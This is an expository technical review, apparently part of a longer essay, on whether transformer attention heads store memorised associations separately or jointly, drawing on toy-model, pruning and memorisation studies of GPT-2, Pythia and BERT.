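A single head can sometimes carry out an entire task, which leaves less reason to divide the task among several heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in its second layer. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the images. The model had to give the label that had followed that image earlier. Because the labels changed randomly from input to input, the model could not rely on memorised image-label pairs.

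The model solved the task with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while because the model was guessing between the two labels in the input. It then rose abruptly to 99.99% as several induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues measured solo and leave-one-out accuracy for the second layer. The strongest head, head 3, reached about 98% alone. Without head 3, the other seven together also reached about 98%, and removing any one of those seven made almost no difference. Head 3 and the other seven were therefore both right on at least about 96% of the inputs, which could not happen if the heads held separate shares. The heads behave much like copies, except that some are weaker and work better together. The model was trained without dropout, so this redundancy did not develop as protection against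 missing heads.

They also trained the model with only one second-layer head switched on throughout, repeating this for each of the eight heads. Each head learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model did. The extra heads apparently sped up training but weren't needed for the final solution. This is one reason a trained model might contain prunable heads even if a single head could perform the task.

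Copying is also a rule that applies equally to every token, which may be why larger models do not necessarily split it by vocabulary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined copying in the Pythia language models for tokens of different frequencies and reported that most of the heads involved belonged to a core shared by all frequency bands. This core contained seven of the eight induction heads in the 410-million-parameter model and all of those in the one-billion-parameter model.

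### Independent computations in shared heads

A transformer trained on a task with separate parts does not necessarily use a separate head for each part. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests this with factored sequence processes, in which several hidden processes run side by side and together produce the sequence of tokens. To predict the next token, the transformer has to keep track of each process, or factor, and the update for one factor does not depend on the others.

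The vectors inside such transformers do separate. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a model trained on a chain of five such processes learned to represent each process in its own set of directions. These sets overlapped almost completely at the start and became perpendicular to one another during training.

The heads, however, did not have to separate in the same way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that a head may specialise in one factor, several heads may combine to update one factor, or a head may contribute to several factors. The arrangement depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the process that generates the data. The spectrum roughly describes how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades.

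As in Dana's model, training constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions, so many ways of dividing the sum between heads give the same prediction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the right update for a factor is to add 1.0 times the signal from an earlier token. Head 1 could attend to this token with weight 0.6 and pass on the signal unchanged, while head 2 attends with weight 0.2 and doubles it, for a total of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. In another model, the heads could attend with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and both pass on the signal unchanged, which gives the same update with different attention patterns.

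The study therefore introduces effective subspace attention, a measure that combines how much each head attends to a token with what the head's output matrix does to the directions that represent one factor. This recovers a regular pattern for the whole layer even when no single head's attention makes sense. This matters for Dana's question because a head whose attention looks uninterpretable may still be part of an exact joint computation. Heads in language models may also share computation in this way. When *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a model's query and key matrices into simpler components, most components had nonzero weights in every head, although the paper calls this only weak evidence of shared computation.

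Sharing is easier to explain when the answer depends on several tokens at once. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, the two heads' attention works like a conditional statement. For instance, if a 4 always takes priority over a 3 in a head's attention, the head attends to a 3 only when there is no 4. Its output for a 3 can therefore also reflect the absence of a 4. This lets each head narrow down the answer further before the model adds the two outputs.

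### Phrases and code in a small language model

Natural text follows rules but also contains phrases that a model has to memorise, so the heads of a model trained on it could plausibly specialise in one or the other. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) looked for this specialisation in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, using a two-layer attention-only model trained on a large collection of text. They refined the local learning coefficient by varying only one head's weights and measuring the error on a chosen kind of text. The result estimates how much information that head contains about that kind of text.

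The model had two induction heads, which Wang and colleagues label 1:6 and 1:7. On general text their coefficients were almost equal at the end of training, but on computer code head 1:6 had a clearly higher one. To check this difference, Wang and colleagues removed each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these more often involved punctuation and other features of syntax. Both heads still carry out the same general rule, so they are only partly specialised.

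Other heads memorised what Wang and colleagues call multigrams, which are common sequences of typically three or four tokens that can contain gaps. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to memorise more multigrams. This is the closest these experiments come to memorisation by attention alone, although multigrams come from natural text and so are far from random.

Early in training, heads in both layers seem to have memorised simple multigrams independently. Later, the first-layer heads lost some of these multigrams and began to pass information to second-layer heads, which shifted to more complex patterns such as nested brackets. Wang and colleagues tested this on head 1:5, which helps to match brackets. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, but only where those outputs fed into 1:5. This increased the error on nested brackets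 from the point in training where they expected the change. By the end of training, it had only a small effect on simple brackets.

"Independently" here means the second-layer heads did not rely on the first-layer heads. Heads within a layer could still have predicted a multigram jointly. The later change requires a second layer, so it could not occur in Dana's model. The coefficients are estimates, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

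### When MLP layers hold the memories

In the experiment with the least structured data, heads seem to do little of the storing. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits. Some sequences appeared far more often than others. No rule could help predict the next bit, so the model had to recognise the sequence from the bits so far and recall what came next. The one-layer models had an attention layer followed by an MLP.

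To find out where these models kept the sequences, Nguyen and colleagues trained them on one set for 40,000 steps and then on a new set for another 40,000. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights from just before the switch. This hybrid predicted the first set better than chance without further training, so at least part of the memory was in the MLP.

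The swap does not rule out that the old attention weights also stored information about the first set, because the hybrid would have lost any such information. Combining the old attention weights with the new MLP would test this.

Other results suggest that the heads mainly gave the MLP information identifying the sequence. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models 1,000 unseen sequences and trained a simple linear classifier to identify each one from the layer's output. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time from early in training when it used the attention output, but stayed well below 50% when it used the MLP output. They also froze the attention weights at many points during training and trained only the MLP on new sequences. The better the classifier could identify sequences from the attention output, the better the MLP learned.

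The heads did divide up the positions in the input. In a model with 16 heads, each head read mostly from its own fixed set of positions, whichever bit the model was predicting. This gave the MLP similar information about a sequence at every step. The heads could also keep reading from the same positions while the MLP stored new sequences, which helps explain why the models memorised the second set faster than the first.

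Adding an MLP would change Dana's task in the same way. One head could copy the first token and the skip term would supply the second. A large enough MLP could then map each pair to its answer, so the other heads would have nothing to store.

### What a random table lacks

Several conditions seem to influence whether heads separate, but the evidence for them varies in strength.

| Condition | Effect on separation | Evidence |
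|---|---|---|
| A task with separate parts | Helps when each part has its own output, but does not guarantee separate heads | Chen and colleagues prove one case, and factored sequences provide counterexamples |
| More heads | Allows one head per part, but extra heads often become redundant | Urdshals and Urdshals trained models with one to four heads |
| Varied data | Favours splitting over a single dominant head when sorting lists | Urdshals and Urdshals changed the gaps in the training lists |
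| Heads that can switch off | Favours heads that each learn one direction | Sagitova and colleagues compared three kinds of attention on the same data |
| An MLP layer | Probably reduces the need for heads to store anything | Nguyen and colleagues swapped MLP weights, but had no matching model without an MLP |

The claims about data and about switching heads off are the best tested, because in both cases the researchers changed one condition and observed how the heads changed. None of the researchers gradually made the parts of a single task less separable to see when the heads stopped dividing the task among themselves.

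A random table has none of the divisions that worked here. Its answers have no separate parts, because each is a single token from the same vocabulary. Its tokens have no order, so no ranges of neighbouring tokens behave alike. A head could still specialise in an arbitrary set of pairs, and might get an initial lead on some of them by chance, as in the regression model.

However, such a lead would probably grow less easily in a random table. In the regression model, a head that gets better at one task does not disturb the others, but pairs in a random table that share a token also share part of a head's weights. Suppose a head starts to favour M for the pair "K, L" by raising M's logit whenever it attends to L. In a table over 50 tokens, 49 other pairs also end in L, and on average only about one of them has M as its answer. For the other 48 or so, the change pushes towards a wrong answer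 unless the head attends to the first token instead or another head compensates. Such compensation is joint storage, and nothing in training discourages it.

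## Pruning heads in trained language models

Dana's argument started from evidence that attention heads can be pruned without loss. That evidence comes mostly from tests on translation, multiple-choice questions and samples of ordinary text. A model can keep its scores on all of these and still lose text that it had memorised word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) found that models could lose most of their memorised text while predicting ordinary text as well as before.

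### Where the claim comes from

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English–French translation model and from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. The translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. When they set each head's output to zero in turn, only eight removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it.

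They then removed heads in groups, starting with those whose outputs affected the model's error least, and did not retrain the remaining model. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped noticeably. Removing more heads made performance drop sharply.

When Michel and colleagues kept only 20% of the encoder's 96 heads, the BLEU score fell from 36 to around 30. The effects of removing heads one at a time do not predict this drop. Those 96 changes add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, so if every head contributed separately, removing all of them would improve translation. Damage that appears only when several heads are missing suggests that heads overlap in what they do, or that later layers make up for a single loss.

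Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads. Their English–Russian translation model lost 38 of its 48 encoder heads and only 0.15 BLEU. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, added a penalty for open gates to the training error, and continued training until most gates had closed. The encoder's weights kept changing, so the last ten heads could take over work from the other 38. They froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not take over that work. Ten heads are evidently enough for the task, but the other 38 may well have been useful before the retraining.

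### Idle, duplicated or compensated for

Many heads in current language models put most of their attention on the first token, a marker that opens every text and has no content. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, argue that these heads are largely idle and place attention on the marker when it isn't needed elsewhere. They scored each head by its average attention on the marker, then zeroed one head at a time in three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Removing high-scoring heads made almost no difference, while removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes clearly reduced accuracy. The high-scoring heads were concentrated in the deeper layers, which may explain why earlier pruning studies found those layers easiest to cut.

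They also removed the highest-scoring heads together, without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

Pruning did more damage on tasks in which the model has to write its own answer. The same Qwen model's score fell from 86.1% to 31.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 44.2% to 37.6% on the factual questions of TriviaQA. The drop in the mathematics score exaggerates the damage to any one prediction, since a single bad step can ruin a long solution. But answers to trivia questions are short, so some of the removed heads probably helped the model recall facts. Kadem and Zheng warn more generally that heads which look redundant on one dataset can be essential on another.

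This matters for Dana's question because a head that stores its own small share of memories could attend to the first token on almost all text unrelated to them, and so look inactive in such a test. Removing it would not lower the score on a benchmark that doesn't require those memories. Sok and colleagues identify heads that do little on MMLU questions, but such a head may store nothing at all or may store memories that those questions don't require.

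The second explanation is that some heads duplicate others. In *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026) group heads that behave alike before choosing which to keep, instead of scoring every head by itself. They take a head's attention patterns on the texts of each class, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure how clearly the patterns differ between classes. They group two heads together if their attention separates the same classes in the same places. They keep the head in each group to which the model's error is most sensitive, then retrain the model for three passes through the data.

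On a five-way sentiment task, the larger version of BERT scored 56.8% with all 384 heads. Pruned with the method of Livertovsky and colleagues, it scored 55.5% with about 47% of its heads and 53.3% with about 15%. With equally few heads, it scored about 31% under two rival methods that did not retrain the model after pruning, but 52.2% under the strongest rival, which trained the weights while choosing the heads. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from retraining. In the smaller BERT, this rival and the method of Livertovsky and colleagues each kept 26 heads in one run, but only 11 were the same. At this level of pruning, the rival averaged 48.4% and the method of Livertovsky and colleagues averaged 51.0%, so quite different sets of heads can support similar performance when the model is retrained.

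The grouping is also limited evidence of duplication, because it is based only on where heads attend, not on what their value-output matrices write. Two heads in the same group could attend to the same token and store different answers for it.

| Study | Model | Heads removed | Retrained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | English–French translation model | 20% | No | No noticeable loss |
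| Michel and colleagues | BERT | 40% | No | No noticeable loss |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian translation model | 38 of 48 in the encoder | Encoder only | Loss of 0.15 BLEU |
| Sok and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning ratio of 25% | No | Accuracy from 67.3% to 63.1%, perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55 |
| Livertovsky and colleagues | BERT-large | About 85% | Yes | Accuracy from 56.8% to 53.3% |

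Compensation, the third explanation, can happen with or without retraining. The ten heads that Voita and colleagues kept could learn new functions during retraining. The backup heads in GPT-2 small take over as soon as the main heads are removed, without any weight changes. All three explanations probably apply to some heads in every large model, and general benchmarks cannot distinguish between them, for the reasons the six-input example illustrated.

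### Pruning and memorised text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro studied GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 1,200 heads, and two Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and 1,024 heads each. They count a sequence as memorised if the model, given the first k tokens and always picking the highest-scoring next token, reproduces the following k tokens exactly. They used k = 16, 32 and 50. They took 20,000 memorised sequences for each Pythia model from a public list, and found between 4,800 and 5,590 for GPT-2-XL, depending on k, by searching OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

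To choose which heads to remove, they gave every head a gate that is either open or closed and froze all the model's own weights. Each gate depends on one trainable number α. A function σ squeezes α into the range from 0 to 1, and the gate is open if σ(α) is above 0.5. Training minimises

max(0, L_gated − L_full) + λ Σ σ(α)

where L_gated and L_full are the prediction errors of the gated and the full model, the sum runs over all heads, and λ is 0.0001. When the gated model predicts the text at least as well as the full one, the first term is zero and only the second acts, which pushes the gates towards closing. A switch has no useful slope for training to follow, so the method borrows the slope of σ.

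All gates start open. After 1,000 steps, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro kept the gate settings that had given the lowest error relative to the full model. These settings are the same for every input, unlike those of the routers that switch heads on and off for each token, so a closed gate removes its head entirely.

They trained one set of gates on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. As a baseline, they removed the same number of heads at random, five times for each model, and averaged the results. The table gives perplexity for WikiText, where lower is better, and accuracy for LAMBADA. The last three columns count exact reproductions at k = 32.

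| Model | Gates trained on | Heads kept | Benchmark score | Full model | Gated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | WikiText | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 → 9.16 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| GPT-2-XL | LAMBADA | 642 of 1,200 | 61.3% → 61.5% | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | WikiText | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 → 7.32 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LAMBADA | 775 of 1,024 | 74.9% → 75.4% | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
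| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 → 6.73 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LAMBADA | 780 of 1,024 | 78.1% → 77.6% | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

In GPT-2-XL, closing 729 gates removed 91.5% of the memorised sequences and slightly improved predictions on WikiText. Random removal also destroyed most of the memorised text, but it made predictions much worse, raising WikiText perplexity to 146.82 in GPT-2-XL and to about 18 in the Pythia models.

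Random pruning removes some heads that matter for every kind of text, whereas the gates keep them. Yet the gated Pythia models reproduced no more of the memorised sequences than the randomly pruned ones. The heads that a model doesn't need for WikiText must therefore matter at least as much to memorised text as an average head does.

The random baseline for GPT-2-XL is unreliable. Its counts for k = 16, 32 and 50 are 140, 330 and 910 with both 471 and 642 heads. In the Pythia models, keeping more heads raised the random count at k = 32 by more than half, so identical averages are very unlikely. At least one set of figures is probably a mistake, but the main result does not depend on these figures.

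These results show that pruning heads is far from lossless for memorised text. This removes an objection to separate storage that relied on pruning being lossless.

### How far the memories are spread

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is distributed across the attention mechanism rather than confined to a small group of heads. Their main reason is that the gates trained on WikiText and on LAMBADA removed different heads, but removing either set suppressed memorised text.

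This is good evidence against one small store shared by all the memories. It doesn't distinguish joint storage from separate storage, though, because removing any large group of heads would also destroy many memories if each head held its own share. If storage is separate, two sets of gates that remove mostly different heads should destroy mostly different sequences. Testing this requires knowing which sequences each set destroys, but the published counts give only totals.

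It would also help to know how much the two sets of removed heads overlap. GPT-2-XL has 1,200 heads, and the sets contain 729 and 558 of them, so at least 87 heads must be in both.

**Strictness of exact reproduction.** A sequence counts as lost if even one token is wrong. If each token independently had a 0.95 probability of surviving pruning, only 44% of 16-token continuations and 8% of 50-token continuations would survive intact. A survival rate of 92.6% per token would be enough to explain the fall from 5,540 sequences to 473. The pruned model could therefore still retain most of each passage and get only a few tokens wrong.

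The real survival rate varies. GPT-2-XL kept 23% of its sequences at k = 50 but only 6% at k = 16. Longer prompts probably help the model reproduce the sequence, and sequences that pass the longer test may be more firmly memorised to begin with.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that exact reproduction can fail even without pruning. They sampled sequences from a public list of text that Pythia models had memorised. When they ran the models on their own computers, 10–20% of the sequences were not reproduced exactly, although only a small fraction of tokens differed. They suspect that tiny numerical differences between machines caused the mismatches.

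The same counts also fit a much more local arrangement. Suppose that each sequence depends on four particular heads and fails if any of them is missing. If 628 of 1,024 heads remain, chosen at random, the share of sequences that survive is (628/1,024)⁴, or 14%, which is about 2,830 of 20,000. The actual count for Pythia-2.8B was 2,875. For the other three Pythia results in the table, this assumption predicts about 6,560, 3,250 and 6,730, compared with actual counts of 6,995, 3,500 and 7,222. (GPT-2-XL would need two or three heads per sequence instead of four.)

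The gates do not choose heads at random, so the close fit may be a coincidence. Even so, it shows that we cannot tell from the totals whether the four heads each predict eight of the 32 tokens alone, as in the independent-heads picture, or produce every token jointly.

Some of the loss may have little to do with memory. Predictions on WikiText improved after pruning, so the gates may have adapted the model to encyclopaedic prose and made it worse at other kinds of text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro score each pruned model only on the benchmark that guided its gates. Measuring perplexity on non-memorised passages from the models' own training data would show whether pruning had made them worse at such text in general.

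Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured confidence as the gap in logits between the top-scoring token and the runner-up. In the full Pythia-2.8B, the average gap was 8.79 on memorised sequences and 2.01 on others. Pruning lowered these to 3.60 and 1.86. In GPT-2-XL, the gap fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised sequences and from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. They take this as a sign that pruning selectively weakens a combined signal from many heads, which would favour joint storage.

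However, the average covers all the tokens that the model generates, including those after its first mistake. After that, the model is no longer reciting, and its lead should shrink to the ordinary level of about 2. The average could therefore fall without any surviving memory becoming weaker. For example, if Pythia-2.8B kept its full lead of 8.79 on a quarter of the tokens and had a lead of 1.86 on the rest, the average would be 3.6, almost exactly the measured value.

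**Agreement between heads.** The study also measures how often a head is saturated, meaning that more than 95% of its attention is on one position, and how often saturated heads attend to the same position. Both were more common on memorised text, and pruning narrowed the difference. In GPT-2-XL, memorised sequences produced 1.76 times as many saturated cases as other sequences before pruning and 1.32 times as many afterwards. Saturation is of interest because of the capacity proof by Mahdavi and colleagues.

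Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro interpret the agreement as coordination on the same evidence. They add that they have not checked how much of the change in agreement results from having fewer saturated heads to compare. A more basic problem is that their definition counts a peak on the first token like any other. Idle heads are highly saturated and all attend to that token, so some of the agreement may come from heads that contribute nothing. Even heads that attend to the same informative token may produce different outputs from it.

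Idle heads could also help explain why the remaining heads of Pythia-2.8B spread their attention more widely after pruning, with an average entropy of 3.65 per head instead of 2.08. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro argue that removing low-entropy heads cannot explain this rise, because the gates were not trained on entropy. But heads that concentrate on the first token have low entropy and can be removed with little effect on the model, so the gates could easily have closed them. If every removed head had had zero entropy, the average would have risen to 3.39 without any change in the other heads. Only the rise from 3.39 to 3.65 has to come from heads that behave differently after the others are removed.

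Such changes make it harder to tell why a sequence was lost. The model may lose a sequence because pruning removed the head that stored it, or because a surviving head received unfamiliar input and no longer helped recall it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is correlational.

**Storage and access.** A model may also need its heads to recall memorised text that they don't store. Nguyen and colleagues trained small models with all attention weights set to zero. The MLP could not distinguish the random bit sequences, and the models failed to learn them. Pruning heads could likewise prevent a language model from recalling text that is still stored in its MLP layers. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave this possibility to future work.

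Measuring how removing each head affects each token would answer several of these questions. The model could be given the correct text before each token, so that an early mistake does not spoil the rest, and the correct token's lead over the runner-up recorded with one head removed. For the 5,540 sequences and 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL, this takes about 6.6 million short runs, which is feasible for such a small model. Separate storage should make each token depend heavily on one head, and joint storage should make it depend moderately on many, unless copies, backups or slack hide the effect of removing a single head.

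### Tracing memorised text to particular heads

Some researchers have searched directly for the heads behind memorised text, and in small models they have sometimes found one. Eichin and colleagues studied 64 passages memorised by Pythia models. Half of the passages appeared more than five times in the training data. They zeroed each head in turn in the three attention layers that seemed most involved. For most heads, this made little difference, but in models with up to one billion parameters, removing a single head in the first layer left only six of the 64 passages memorised and raised the error on other text by about 0.25.

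That result is inconsistent both with each head storing different sequences and with storage spread evenly over many heads. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the head belongs to a mechanism shared by many memorised passages. Every later layer receives the first layer's output, so one head in the first layer can be a bottleneck for passages stored elsewhere.

Their analysis of training supports the same conclusion. Updates that helped the model learn the memorised passages were most consistent in the MLP layers. But when they looked for the smallest set of parameters whose removal would erase the passages, most were in the attention layers. In the one-billion-parameter model, zeroing about two in every 100,000 parameters was enough, and it barely affected other text. The model may have learned much of the content in its MLPs but needed a few attention weights to retrieve it.

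Eichin and colleagues found no head with a comparable effect in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. They suspect that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies, but they searched only a few layers and removed only one head at a time.

*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that a single head could account for all memorised text. Many passages that models reproduce exactly are partly predictable from the prompt, for example because they repeat a pattern. Dentan and colleagues trained image-recognition networks to sort passages into guessed, recalled and non-memorised groups, using attention patterns from three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The networks' F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, was at least 89% for each group. An older scheme, based partly on how often a passage appeared in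 training, reached only 64.7% for its worst group.

Guessed passages mainly involved the lower layers, while recalled passages relied on attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. A 2024 study traced memorised paragraphs in a small GPT-Neo model to one lower-layer head, and Dentan and colleagues argue that such a head probably serves guessing more than recall. Guessing may not explain the head that Eichin and colleagues found, because they excluded passages with repeated parts, which are among the easiest to guess. Dentan and colleagues cannot settle this question, because their networks received only the maximum and average attention in each layer and could not distinguish individual heads.

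Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do not separate guessed passages from recalled ones in their pruning counts. A pruned model can fail to reproduce a guessed passage because it has lost a general skill, such as copying.

Other experiments disabled whole layers of attention. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, made every token attend only to itself in one layer at a time, in GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. This keeps the size of the layer's output closer to normal than setting it to zero would. In the last quarter of the layers, the change greatly reduced exact reproduction of memorised text with little effect on benchmark scores. In early layers it made the models incoherent, so the loss of memorised text there is not evidence of a specific role in memorisation.

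*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) compared several ways of pruning a model to reduce memorisation. Pruning only the attention layers reduced memorisation most but raised perplexity considerably. Pruning the deeper layers gave a better balance between reducing memorisation and limiting the rise in perplexity. Neither study removed individual heads, so the heads within a layer could have stored the text either separately or jointly.

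*Reason to Rote* (2025) removed individual heads from models that had memorised particular labels as well as learning to reason. If the models looked up each label in one place, removing an important head should damage memorised answers as much as reasoned ones. The memorised answers were damaged less, and the paper concludes that the models spread each label's signal over many input tokens and intermediate results. But it removed the heads with the greatest effect on the models' performance, and this selection could easily miss heads that matter mainly for a few memorised labels.

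Memorised text seems harder to remove from larger models. Menta and colleagues found that disabling one layer's attention reduced memorisation less in larger models, and Eichin and colleagues found no single critical head in models above one billion parameters. Larger models may hold more copies of each passage or combine weaker contributions from more heads, but removing one head or one layer at a time does not distinguish between these explanations.

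## Reading what single heads compute from their weights

In a one-layer attention-only transformer, researchers can work out what a head computes from the weights alone, whereas removing the head only shows what the model loses without it. Each head's weights multiply out into a separate lookup table, which is the strongest argument for treating heads as separate memories.

### One lookup table per head

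A transformer with no attention layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is learn a bigram table, which records how likely each token is to follow any other. Elhage and colleagues show that the skip term of a one-layer model still contains such a table. The table often covers pairs that no general rule explains, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Each head then adds a table of skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token, with any number of other tokens between the first two. In one of their examples, "Israel" appears earlier in the text, the current token is "K", and the head raises the logit of "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. The head's query-key matrix determines how strongly "K" attends to "Israel", and its value-output matrix determines how attending to "Israel" changes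 the logit of "nes". Multiplying these matrices by the embeddings and unembeddings turns each into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Much of what these tables contain is copying. In 10 of the 12 heads in one model, attending to a token mainly raised the logit of that token. Elhage and colleagues inferred this from the eigenvalues of the value-output tables. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. They warn that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of particular tokens. Copying is a general rule, so the Knesset entry is closer to what Dana was looking for. Dana's pairs are the shortest possible skip-trigrams, with nothing between the earlier token and the current one.

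A head cannot fill in its skip-trigram table freely, however. The effect of an earlier token on a possible next token is always a product:

(attention from the current token to the earlier token) × (effect of the earlier token on the next token)

Neither factor involves both the current token and the next token. To complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a head has to attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and attending to "keep" has to raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs and found them often.

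Other parts of the model can correct these bugs, but then the head alone no longer gives the answer. In this example with invented numbers, the skip term uses only the current token, and the head uses only the fact that "keep" came earlier.

| Input | Source of the logits | the | mind | bay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | Skip term | 3 | 1 | 0 | the |
| keep … in | Head | 0 | 3 | 3 | tie |
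| keep … in | Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 | mind |
| keep … at | Skip term | 3 | 0 | 1 | the |
| keep … at | Head | 0 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| keep … at | Sum | 3 | 3 | 4 | bay |

Both tables are easy to read, and the model completes both phrases correctly, but neither the head nor the skip term can complete either phrase alone. Like the heads in the construction by Nichani and colleagues, the head raises the score of every answer compatible with one token, and the sum of the contributions determines which answer is chosen.

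### Heads as small language models

Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models*, go further and describe each head as a "mini-LM", a small language model that maps tokens to next tokens. They derive this from the way gradient descent changes the value-output table of a one-layer model. After each training example, the change is

η (y − p) āᵀ

Here ā is the attention-weighted average of the input tokens, y is a list with a 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others, p is the list of the model's predicted probabilities, and η is the learning rate. Each step links the attended tokens more strongly to the correct next token and less strongly to the incorrect tokens that the model predicted.

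The derivation treats a single head alone. In a layer with several heads, p depends on the sum of all their logits, so what one head learns depends on the others. If the other heads already give the correct token a probability close to 1, then y − p is close to zero and this head learns almost nothing from the example. If the others favour a wrong token, this head learns to lower that token's logit. The head therefore learns to correct the rest of the model, whereas a separate language model would learn the whole answer.

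The mini-LM description depends on two assumptions that Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty take from Elhage and colleagues. The first is that each head reads from and writes to the residual stream linearly and independently of the others. The second is that heads typically use only a small part of the stream, so two heads can work in separate subspaces without interacting.

Two heads that write to separate subspaces can still store an answer jointly, because the unembedding reads the whole stream. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and head 1 writes (1, 0) while head 2 writes the perpendicular vector (0, 1). If the unembedding vectors for K, L and M are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), the heads produce the same logits as in the first example of joint storage. Head 1 alone predicts K, head 2 alone predicts L, and the sum of their outputs predicts M.

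For deep models, Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty accept that nobody can determine a head's exact map from tokens to next tokens, because MLP layers and normalisation intervene and later heads use the output of earlier ones. They assume that each head learns to write in particular directions. They also expect every head to hold many associations on top of one another, since the training data contain far more of them than a model has heads. Removing a head to get rid of one bad association would therefore destroy useful ones. Their method instead rotates the heads' outputs, with angles fitted on 6 to 20 examples per task. This improved performance on prompts without worked examples by an average of 23.81% across four models and several tasks. The improvement shows that head outputs are a good place to intervene, but it could occur whether heads store answers separately or jointly.

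### How far averages describe a head

If heads were fixed lookup tables, their average behaviour should describe them well. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured each head's average attention from one kind of token to another over a large collection of text. They note that, for four heads in GPT-2 small that always attend to the previous token, this average "is just a bigram statistic". When such a head is at "York", its average attention to "New" is the share of occurrences of "York" that come right after "New".

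This bigram statistic describes where the heads attend, unlike the bigram table in the skip term, which describes what the model predicts. The statistic describes these heads only on average. In any particular text, a previous-token head puts all its attention on one token, while the average spreads attention over everything in the context.

To find out how much such averages leave out, Adler and colleagues replaced every head's output with an estimate based on average attention and on the average vector that each kind of token passes on. The estimate ignores word order. They did this at 19 points in the training of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, for the 1,000 most frequent kinds of token. They measured the resulting increase in prediction error in nats. An increase of one nat means that the probability of the correct token is typically lower by a factor of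 about 2.7.

During roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement raised the models' error by only a few thousandths of a nat, although training lowered the error by more than three nats over the same period. This increase then grew sharply around the time that induction heads form. In fully trained GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, it was 2.36 nats on ordinary text, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to less than a tenth of its original value. The larger Pythia models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but all three did about equally badly with averaged heads. A fixed table per head therefore describes a model well only very early in training.

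Even the early result provides little evidence about independence. Adler and colleagues replaced all the heads together, so they tested whether the sum of the averages works. The early heads had also hardly begun to differ in what they attend to. At the start of training, a head's attention varied by a factor of only about 1.5 between kinds of token, compared with more than 20 at the end.

### Features that need several heads

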